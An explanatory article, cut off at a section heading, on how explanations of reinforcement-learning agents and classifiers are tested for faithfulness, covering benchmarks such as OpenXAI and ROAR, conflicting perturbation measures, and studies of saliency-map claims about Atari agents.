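# Testing whether explanations of AI agents are reliable

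## What an explanation of an agent claims, and what a test of it needs

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the behaviour of agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to take a series of actions in an environment. Such agents play video games, steer robots and time traffic lights. Most run on neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for an action directly from a network's weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations such as heat maps over a game screen, small decision trees, selected video clips and paragraphs of English. Each explanation is a claim about why the agent acts as it does, and the claim may be wrong.

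Researchers have invented explanation methods faster than they have tested them. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 238 works in the field. Only 55 included a comparison with another method's explanations, and also 55 included a user study.

### A cart, a pole and a policy

In one example task, an agent has to keep a pole hinged upright on a cart from falling by pushing the cart left or right along a short track. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which here consists of four numbers, called features: the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle and the rate at which that angle is changing. The agent then takes an action, which is a push to the left or right. The environment returns a new state and a reward, such as 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole falls.

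The policy, usually written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may name one action outright or give each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the pole is leaning to the right. If the agent pushes right, it brings the cart back under the pole and can go on balancing indefinitely, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it pushes left, the pole topples after three more rewards, for a return of 2.71. These two figures are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the same expectation when the policy picks the first action too.

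A real agent has to estimate these values. A deep Q-network, one common design, outputs an estimated value for each action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic designs learn a policy and a value function together, often in a single network with two outputs.

### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each feature by its importance to an output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the state, records the policy's output on each, fits a linear model to the results and uses the model's weights as the importance scores. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. When the state is an image, researchers usually draw the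 attribution as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation presents a state close to the real one in which the policy would have acted differently. For example, the agent would have pushed left if the pole had leaned two degrees less. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate the policy and shown in its place. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the reader of a surrogate studies an approximation, not the original policy.

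Summaries select a few moments from an agent's episodes to show how it behaves overall. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes one such method, HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest action value. The leaning pole above would score 10 − 2.71 = 7.29 and probably be selected, while a state in which either push is harmless would score near zero. Any error in the agent's value estimates carries over into the ranking.

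Written explanations give the reasons for an agent's actions in ordinary language. Some systems fill in a template with information from the state. Others generate free text, sometimes after training on reasons that people supplied. An agent built on a language model can write its own account, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls a self-explanation.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

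An explanation is faithful when it accurately represents what the target model does and depends on. It is plausible when it convinces a reader, and useful when it helps someone do a task better. Papers often conflate these properties, partly because a good explanation should have all three.

The cart example shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the network has learned to respond to how fast the pole is turning and almost ignores how far it leans. The agent pushes right, and the explanation given is that the pole was leaning right. Any engineer would find that plausible. But if someone tilts the simulated pole to the left while keeping its rate of turn the same, the policy still pushes right, so the explanation is unfaithful. It would be faithful to say that the lean made hardly any difference, but many readers would think that was a mistake.

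An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text model that displays a heat map supposedly showing which words led to each output. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People learn to distrust outputs whose maps highlight punctuation, so they perform better with the maps than without them, even though the maps have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs. Measuring only users' performance would make these explanations look successful.

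Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to the common method of comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people marked by hand, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) classifies as a test of plausibility. The hand-marked highlights record what a person would attend to. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that agreement with outside annotations confirms an explanation only if the model already tracks the world as the annotators do. The odd cart policy does not, so an explainer that correctly reported that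 the policy neglects the pole's angle would get a lower score for doing so.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) reports the view that faithfulness is not always necessary, because an approximate account can give particular users enough understanding for particular tasks. The paper still holds that a useful explanation needs a high degree of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They therefore call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Graded measures seem right for agents, because an explanation may be accurate in the states an agent visits routinely and much less accurate elsewhere.

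*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* treats stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, as a precondition of faithfulness. With agents, instability counts against an explainer only where the policy's action stays the same. Near the upright position, a tiny change in the pole's angle can make the policy push in the other direction, and a faithful explanation should then change as well.

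Simulatability is an attempt to measure understanding by how well a person who has read the explanation can predict what the target model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called forward simulation, proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which participants see the input and the explanation and guess the model's output without access to the model. The experimenter can then run the model to check whether each guess is right. The measure can still be wrong in both directions. Someone who has balanced a broom on one hand will predict most of the cart's pushes without an explanation, and a faithful explanation may be too intricate for anyone to use.

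### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

Over a single time step, an agent looks much like a classifier that takes the state as its input and returns the action as its label, so tools such as LIME and saliency maps are easy to apply to agents. Problems arise when the agent acts over more than one step.

Actions have delayed effects. A push that looks harmless may make the pole fall twenty steps later. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the resulting problem of credit assignment, in which late or sparse feedback makes it hard to tell which action produced the outcome. A person seeking an explanation has the same difficulty, since the reason for an action may lie well before or after it. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent must pick up a coloured key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. A good explanation of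 why the agent moves right is that it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock lies to the right. An attribution over the current state can express that only if the state records which key the agent holds.

An agent's actions also determine which states it meets, whereas a classifier's data set exists independently of it. A tester therefore has to decide which states to score an explanation on, and the choice affects the result. For example, a decision tree used as a surrogate may copy 95 per cent of the cart's pushes in the states that the original policy visits, then make one wrong push and reach a steep lean that the original never reached. The tree has no example to imitate there. Its agreement with the policy on recorded states is therefore weak evidence of what would happen next, so some researchers run the explanation of a whole policy as an agent.

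The third difficulty is that there are several things to explain about an agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (what follows from it, such as the return) and predictions (estimates of what will follow). Its example is a self-driving car that navigates by road signs, each of which gives a direction and a distance to the destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the direction explains the behaviour. But turning left would lead to the destination by a route of equal length, so the sign does not affect the distance travelled. The car ignores the distance printed on the sign, but that distance helps anyone estimating how long the trip will take.

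An actor-critic network outputs both a value estimate and a policy, so a reader can mistake an explanation of the value for an explanation of the action. Suppose the cart is near the end of its track. An attribution computed from the value output may correctly point to the cart's position, because the episode is likely to end soon, while the push itself depends on the pole. A reader who takes that attribution as a reason for the push will be misinformed, even though the attribution is correct for the value output. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) showed that Shapley values for a value function explain the function's predictions but not the agent's performance. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the different calculation needed to explain performance, which hides features from the agent in a single state, lets the original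 policy act everywhere else, and attributes the change in expected return to those features.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for explanations is a fixed procedure that different researchers can repeat on different explanation methods. It needs target models to explain, methods to compare, a reference answer for each explanation, and a score for how closely the two match. It also needs a control, which is a deliberately bad explanation that should score badly.

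The hard part of the test is finding a reference answer. Agarwal and colleagues observe that no ground-truth explanations exist for a large trained model, so the reference has to come from somewhere else.

One source of ground truth is a planted rule. The tester builds or trains the policy so that its reasons are known in advance, then checks whether the explainer recovers them. Beechey and colleagues give a small example that shows the appeal of this method and a complication. Two cars reach the junction, and both turn right when they can read the whole sign. Car A uses only the direction. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Each picks at random when it lacks the information it uses. The Shapley values for turning right are as follows.

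| Car | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For car A, learning the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1 whether or not the distance is already known, so direction gets all the credit. For car B, learning either feature first raises the probability to 1 and learning the second adds nothing, so the two features share the credit. Watching the cars at this junction with the whole sign visible would never reveal this difference.

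The figures depend on what each car does when part of the sign is hidden, and a trained policy seldom comes with a rule for that. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent visits that match the known features. A feature the policy never uses can then still get credit if it is correlated with one the policy does use. For example, the cart's policy might ignore the pole's angle, but the angle would still score above zero because it carries information about the rate of turn. Filling in the hidden values independently of the known ones removes that credit, but it may combine features in ways that never occur. A planted rule is therefore a clear reference only once the tester has said whether "important" refers to the information in a feature or to the network's use of it.

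Testers can also check an explanation by intervening and observing how the model responds. If an attribution ranks the pole's angle as the most important feature, changing the angle should change the action, while changing the lowest-ranked feature should not. With written explanations from language models, testers can change the question or insert errors into the stated reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This approach works on any policy that testers can run, without planting a rule in it first. Its weakness is that the altered inputs can be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. There is also no neutral way to remove a feature. Setting the pole's angle to zero, for example, gives the policy the input for an upright pole. Different replacements give different results, and faithfulness scores based on them can conflict for the same explanation.

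A tester can compare a surrogate with the policy more directly, because both pick actions. The tester measures how often the surrogate picks the same action as the policy, which many papers call fidelity.

The remaining option is to have people predict what the policy will do and compare their guesses with its actual behaviour, as in forward simulation. Unlike the other tests, this one includes the reader, but a low score could mean that the explanation is unfaithful or merely that it is confusing.

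Whatever an explanation is scored against, the score means little without a control to compare it with. With four features, an attribution that ranks them at random will put the right one first a quarter of the time. A surrogate that always pushes right will agree with a balancing policy on roughly half its pushes. In a prediction study, the control group sees the same states without the explanation, so the explanation gets no credit for what people can predict by common sense. That control would not expose Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation trick, because the heat maps do help users. Swapping the heat maps among the cases the model got right, and separately among those it got wrong, would expose it. Users would do just as well as before, so the particular words each map highlighted cannot have been what helped them.

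## Tests of explanations built for classifiers

Researchers developed many tests of explanations for classifiers before applying them to agents. Some tests score an explanation against a known answer, and others intervene on the features it ranks highest. Both designs have faults that carry over to agent benchmarks.

### Known answers

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source benchmark for feature attributions on tabular data such as credit records. It includes seven real data sets, a synthetic data generator, trained models, six explainers and, as a control, a method that assigns importance at random.

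A model trained on synthetic data may not learn the rule used to label it. Suppose a tester generates records with features A, B, C and D and labels them by a rule that uses only A and B. If C closely follows A, and D closely follows B, a network can label nearly every record correctly from C and D. An explainer that correctly names C and D will then lose points, because the reference answer describes the data and not the model. Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection against earlier synthetic benchmarks. High accuracy does not answer the objection because, as Oh and Jin argue, a model can track outcomes reliably without sharing the structure that produces them.

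OpenXAI removes the correlations that would let one feature stand in for another. Its generator places the records in well-separated clusters and draws the features independently of one another within each cluster. Each feature has a one-in-four chance of being included in a cluster's rule, with a random weight between −1 and 1. The included features are the reference answer for every record in that cluster.

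The theorem in the paper's appendix guarantees only that the most accurate model trained on such data will follow the planted rule, though the main text claims this for any accurate model. A planted feature with a weight of 0.02 changes very few labels, so a network can be accurate without using it. An explainer that correctly leaves the feature out would again lose points. Testers who plant a rule therefore still need to check that the trained model uses it.

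Logistic regression avoids this problem. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so we know that the model uses its coefficients. OpenXAI takes them as the reference answer on its real data sets and scores an attribution by how well it matches them. Feature agreement is the share of the top K features that the attribution and the reference have in common. Rank agreement counts only those features that also hold the same position in both rankings. Other scores measure whether the signs match or compare the whole ranking. For scores that depend on K, OpenXAI combines the results for all values of K.

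The benchmark also has two scores that need no reference answer. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how far the predicted probability moves when a little random noise is added to the features that the explanation ranks highest. A larger change is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures the same for the remaining features, where a smaller change is better. The results below are for logistic regression on HELOC, a credit data set with 23 features.

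| Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.096 |

SHAP looks hardly better than chance, but much of this is due to the choice of reference. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In a logistic regression, this is the feature's coefficient times a factor common to all features, so the gradient gets full marks almost by definition. For a linear score with independent features, SHAP instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

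For example, a cart policy might score pushing right by adding the pole's lean to three times its rate of turn, where both average zero. If the pole is leaning but not turning, the gradient ranks the rate of turn first because the score is most sensitive to it. SHAP gives the rate of turn a value of zero because it did not raise this state's score above the average. Both are correct, but a benchmark that uses the coefficients as its reference will give SHAP a lower score, because SHAP measures how much each input contributed to this state's score rather than how sensitive the score is to that input.

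PGI and PGU do not independently check this, because adding similar noise to every feature also moves the output in proportion to the coefficients. An explanation that matches the coefficients less closely can even score better. On the Adult Income data set, LIME's feature agreement was 0.924 and the plain gradient's was 0.999, yet LIME's PGI was slightly higher, at 0.126 against 0.124. Because the coefficients are known here, the higher PGI cannot mean that LIME recovered them better.

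The methods rank differently again on stability. OpenXAI measures instability as the largest relative change in the explanation per relative change in the input, among nearby inputs with the same predicted label. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, matched the coefficients almost perfectly. But its instability, on a logarithmic scale averaged over all the data sets, was in the same range as that of random attributions, roughly 10 to 15, while plain gradients scored 3.16. A method can therefore rank the features correctly and still give noticeably different numbers for two almost identical inputs.

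### Deleting features and retraining

A deep network has no coefficients to check an explanation against, so the obvious test is to delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the network performs. But a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the network may fail on it whichever half is missing.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two causes of failure with a four-step procedure called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

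1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Repeat this five times, because training results vary.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the attribution scores.

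The new network was trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so any remaining loss of accuracy should come from lost information. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard network reached 76.68 per cent accuracy on intact images. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90 per cent of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy dropped to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network still reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

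They confirmed the point on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so this ranking looked like a good explanation. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

The main experiment tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections, with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking of pixels and a filter that picks out edges. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, all widely used, did worse than the random ranking at every level of deletion and no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad did not help either. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared (which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them) and VarGrad (which takes their variance), did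 far better than the random ranking.

This result is weaker evidence against the losing methods than it seems, because ROAR never tests the network that the attributions were meant to explain. Suppose a cart carries two identical gyroscopes and its policy uses only the left one. A faithful explanation identifies the left gyroscope. If the tester deletes that gyroscope's readings and retrains, the new policy will learn to use the right gyroscope and balance just as well, so the faithful explanation will appear worthless. ROAR can also make an unfaithful explanation look good, because deleting a feature that the original network ignored can hurt a new network that would have used it.

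Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is different from the original. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original, and that if inputs are redundant, testing several levels of deletion will show a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy is gone. Such a drop does show that copies existed, but it cannot show which copy the original network used, which a faithful explanation must identify. With agents, a retrained policy may also visit different states, which further complicates the test.

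Song, Cha and Seo (2023) used two controls to expose another weakness of ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. From bird photographs, they deleted either scattered random pixels or one solid rectangle in a random position, neither of which depends on the network. With half of each image deleted, accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent for the scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent deleted, it was 62 and 5 per cent. A network can apparently fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird. ROAR would therefore rate the random rectangle as a much better explanation than the random pixels.

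Attribution maps vary in the same way, since some highlight compact regions and others scattered dots. To find out whether this affects their scores, Song and colleagues blurred the maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add any information about the network. In the notation of information theory,

I(Z; blurred map | X) ≤ I(Z; original map | X)

where X is the image, Z stands for the network and the explainer, and I measures how much the map reveals about Z once the image is known. Blurring nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. Many of the individual improvements were small, but the direction was consistent. A variant called ROAD, designed to reduce other biases in ROAR, did no better, with improvements in 78 of 81.

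They also constructed a case in which a map's ROAR score improves when the map loses all its information about the model. The input is two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. The original map highlights whichever coin the model relies on. When it highlights coin 2, deleting that coin earns no credit because the label can still be read from coin 1. A map that always highlights coin 1 reveals nothing about the model, but it scores better because deleting coin 1 always removes the label.

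Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two methods that scored best tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of their maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect: smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods with smoother maps. Song and colleagues still support using ROAR, but recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score. A random map with equally compact patches would also be a fairer control than one with scattered pixels.

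### Models that deceive the explainer

A dishonest developer can also exploit out-of-distribution inputs. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can be designed so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, such explanations can misstate how much the model relies on a sensitive attribute such as race and persuade users that an unfair model is fair.

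LIME and SHAP can give misleading explanations because they run the model on altered records, many of which have combinations of values that no real person has. For example, a lender's model could detect these artificial records and judge them by length of credit history, while judging real applicants by race. An explanation based mostly on the artificial records would identify credit history as the deciding factor, even though every loan depended on race.

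The same trick can defeat a test that perturbs inputs. If a tester adds noise to the credit history, the model may treat the noisy record as artificial, and its output will then respond to credit history as the explanation predicted. If the tester changes the applicant's race in a way that makes the record look artificial, the output may not change, and the false explanation would pass both checks. Agreement between an explainer and a perturbation test is therefore weak evidence when both rely on the same kind of artificial input.

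Such a test can also give misleading results when nobody built the network to defeat it, because training does little to determine how a network responds to artificial records. The best protection is to compare cases that could really occur, such as two real applicants who differ mainly in one respect. This is easier with agents, because a simulator can often produce a changed state that still obeys the rules of the environment.

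### Three measures and their conflicts

Many perturbation tests use one of three measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares all three. In the formulas, x is the input and s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted label.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to attributions that give every feature a number. The tester perturbs the input by a random amount I. The attribution φ predicts how much the score should fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

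infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature, and E is the average over the perturbations. A lower score is better.

DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text classifiers. Both apply to a rationale R, a set of features singled out as important but not scored individually.

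sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R deleted)

A small sufficiency gap means that the features named in the explanation support the output nearly as well on their own as the full input does. High comprehensiveness means that the model's score for that output falls when those features are removed.

These measures can conflict even on a model with only three sensors. Suppose the model's score is 0 if sensors A and B are both off. If at least one of them is on, the score is 0.6, plus 0.4 if sensor C is also on. In this example, all three sensors are on, so the score is 1.

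| Explanation | Score with only these on | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Score with these off | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| {C} | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Of the two explanations that name a single sensor, {A} scores better on sufficiency and {C} on comprehensiveness. Sensor A alone produces most of the score, but switching it off has no effect because B compensates. Sensor C contributes nothing on its own, but the score drops without it. The measures still disagree when explanations can name two sensors, since {A, C} has the better sufficiency gap and {A, B} the better comprehensiveness. Naming all three would give a perfect result on both measures but be uninformative, so a comparison has to hold the number of features fixed.

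Infidelity can rank the same two explanations of a model in opposite orders, depending on which sensors the tester switches off. If the tester switches off one sensor at a time, chosen at random, the score falls by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. An attribution of those numbers has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values are about 0.37 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.27 for C, and their infidelity is about 0.10. If the tester instead switches off all three sensors at once, the score falls by 1. The Shapley values add up to 1, so their infidelity is now 0, while the first attribution adds up to only 0.4 and has an infidelity of 0.36.

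### Choosing a measure

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can arise between any two of the three measures. They construct a four-feature model, an input and three attributions for which each measure ranks a different attribution first. To find the source of the conflict, they divide a measure into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment rule determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including the following five.

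| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random perturbations | Small squared error in the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Drop in score, paired with the summed attributions of the replaced features | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Large drop in score | Single comparison |
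| Sufficiency | Only the named features | High remaining score | Single comparison |
| PGI | Inputs with noise on the top-ranked features | Large change in either direction | Mean |

ROAR does not fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Every number in the sensor example is exact and the rankings still conflict, so the disagreement between these measures cannot come from imprecise measurement of a single quantity. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a bare list of features does not specify a claim about that behaviour. The explanation {A} could mean that A alone keeps the score fairly high, which is true, or that the score would fall without A, which is false. Nobody can check the explanation without knowing which meaning is intended.

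They conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure, and they test this on credit refusals. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the applicant's characteristics, and reports the largest contributions.

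A refusal notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving the loan, and help the applicant see where the application fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published example used a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

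Interactions between characteristics are harder to handle. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation gives each of the interacting characteristics 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting characteristic would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

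Ranking characteristics by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem in this case but create one where either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one fault would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither any credit. Sensors A and B have the same structure. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and they do not examine whether the purpose of the notice justifies the assessment rule or the aggregation. On this evidence, a purpose can narrow the choice of measure without determining it.

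Even so, their argument is useful for agents. An engineer who wants to know what happens if one of the cart's sensors fails needs a measure like comprehensiveness. For building a cheaper cart with as few sensors as possible, sufficiency is more suitable. The tester should state the purpose before computing any scores, because someone who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever measure makes the explainer look better.

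Auditors may still want a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a trust score

T = αR + βF, where α + β = 1

R is robustness, a measure of stability that approaches 1 when small random changes to the input barely alter the explanation. F is fidelity, calculated by replacing the top-ranked features with their averages and comparing the model's outputs before and after. Both weights are 0.5 by default. The score is appealing because anyone can use it to rank explainers quickly, and because the weights make the trade-off between stability and fidelity explicit.

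The fidelity part has a serious defect. Ralinirina and colleagues say a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. But their formula, as printed, is 1 minus the relative change in the output, so it equals 1 when removing those features changes nothing. In the sensor example, {A} would score 1 and {C} only 0.6. Their results follow the formula. For LIME explanations of a neural network, removing the top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, which they take as evidence that those features matter, but by the formula the output changed by less than 2 per cent. An explainer that always ranked the same irrelevant features highest would get the maximum robustness score and a high fidelity score.

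Reversing the formula would still leave the problem of adding two unlike quantities. Ralinirina and colleagues tried their score on a small data set about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. For one highly confident model, fidelity was about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether they removed three features or 82. They acknowledge that fidelity could no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The trust scores were still 0.799 for SHAP and 0.640 for LIME, and almost all of the difference came from robustness, which was 0.978 for SHAP and 0.658 for LIME. The audit showed only that SHAP's explanations were more stable, but a reader who saw only the trust scores would conclude that SHAP deserved more trust.

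Ralinirina and colleagues suggest choosing the weights according to the explanation's purpose, favouring stability when the audience is non-technical staff and fidelity when a regulator needs an accurate account of the model. Shanklin and colleagues ask for reasons of this kind, but these reasons apply only to the choice of weights. The trust score also fixes how to remove a feature and which response to reward, and adjusting α and β cannot correct a bad decision about either.

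## Checking saliency claims in Breakout and Amidar by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used a game simulator to test explanations based on saliency maps. They edited the state of two Atari games, had the game draw the new screen, and checked whether the saliency map changed as the explanation implied.

The best-known of these explanations concerns Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. If the ball gets through a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, it bounces between the ceiling and the top row and clears many bricks quickly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) saw the far left of the wall become salient for about 70 frames and concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode". They computed the saliency map from the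 network's value output, so even taken at face value, it concerns the network's predicted reward rather than why the paddle moved.

### Three ways to compute saliency

The Jacobian method uses gradients. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied it to agents by differentiating an output with respect to each pixel and dropping the sign:

saliency of pixel p = |∂V(s)/∂p|

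Here V is the state value, and a second map uses the output that compares actions instead. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the horizon and the score, while the action map highlighted cars about to hit the player's car. Greydanus and colleagues object that a gradient describes tiny pixel changes, which may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game.

Their own perturbation method blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how far the policy's outputs move:

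saliency of patch = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

The sum is over the actions, where z is the network's raw score for an action before the blur and z′ is its score after. The network converts these scores into action probabilities. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 0, 1 and 2, the agent's preferred move changes from left to right, and the saliency is ½(4 + 0 + 4) = 4. If blurring changes them to 4, 1 and −2, the agent prefers left even more strongly than before, and the saliency is again 4. The map therefore shows that the patch affects the scores, but not in which direction or whether the action would change.

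Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, proposed object saliency. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over the object in the background colour, and computes

saliency of object = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

This measure can be positive or negative. If moving right in Ms. Pac-Man has a value of 10 with a ghost on the screen and 14 with the ghost painted over, the ghost scores −4, which indicates that the ghost is bad for the agent.

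There is evidence that such maps can locate information a policy relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player, adding pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random values there instead. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but their perturbation maps clearly differed in all three games tested. This result supports claims about where the important information is, but the tunnel claim also describes what the agent does with it.

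### The survey of claims

Atrey and colleagues looked at 90 papers that cited the work introducing these three methods or attention saliency, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Attention saliency comes from networks with a built-in component that weights parts of the image.

| Saliency method | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims backed by a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
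| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treated the salient area as what the agent was focusing on. Two of the three experiments came from one paper by Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside it, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, although this no longer worked. In the third, Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for air, then watched further games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

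The percentages depend heavily on a few papers. Of the 46 claims listed in the appendix, 17 came from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. The share that reported an experiment is still small when counted by paper, at two of 11.

Some of the claims were unfalsifiable as written, meaning that no observation could count against them. One paper claimed that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Another claimed that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly overtaken enough cars. Atrey and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could falsify a misunderstanding. A testable version of the diver claim would drop the word "misunderstood", which only gives the impression of knowing what the agent was thinking, and predict only that the agent will fire just as often if the tester replaces a diver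 with an enemy in the same position.

### Why they edited the game state

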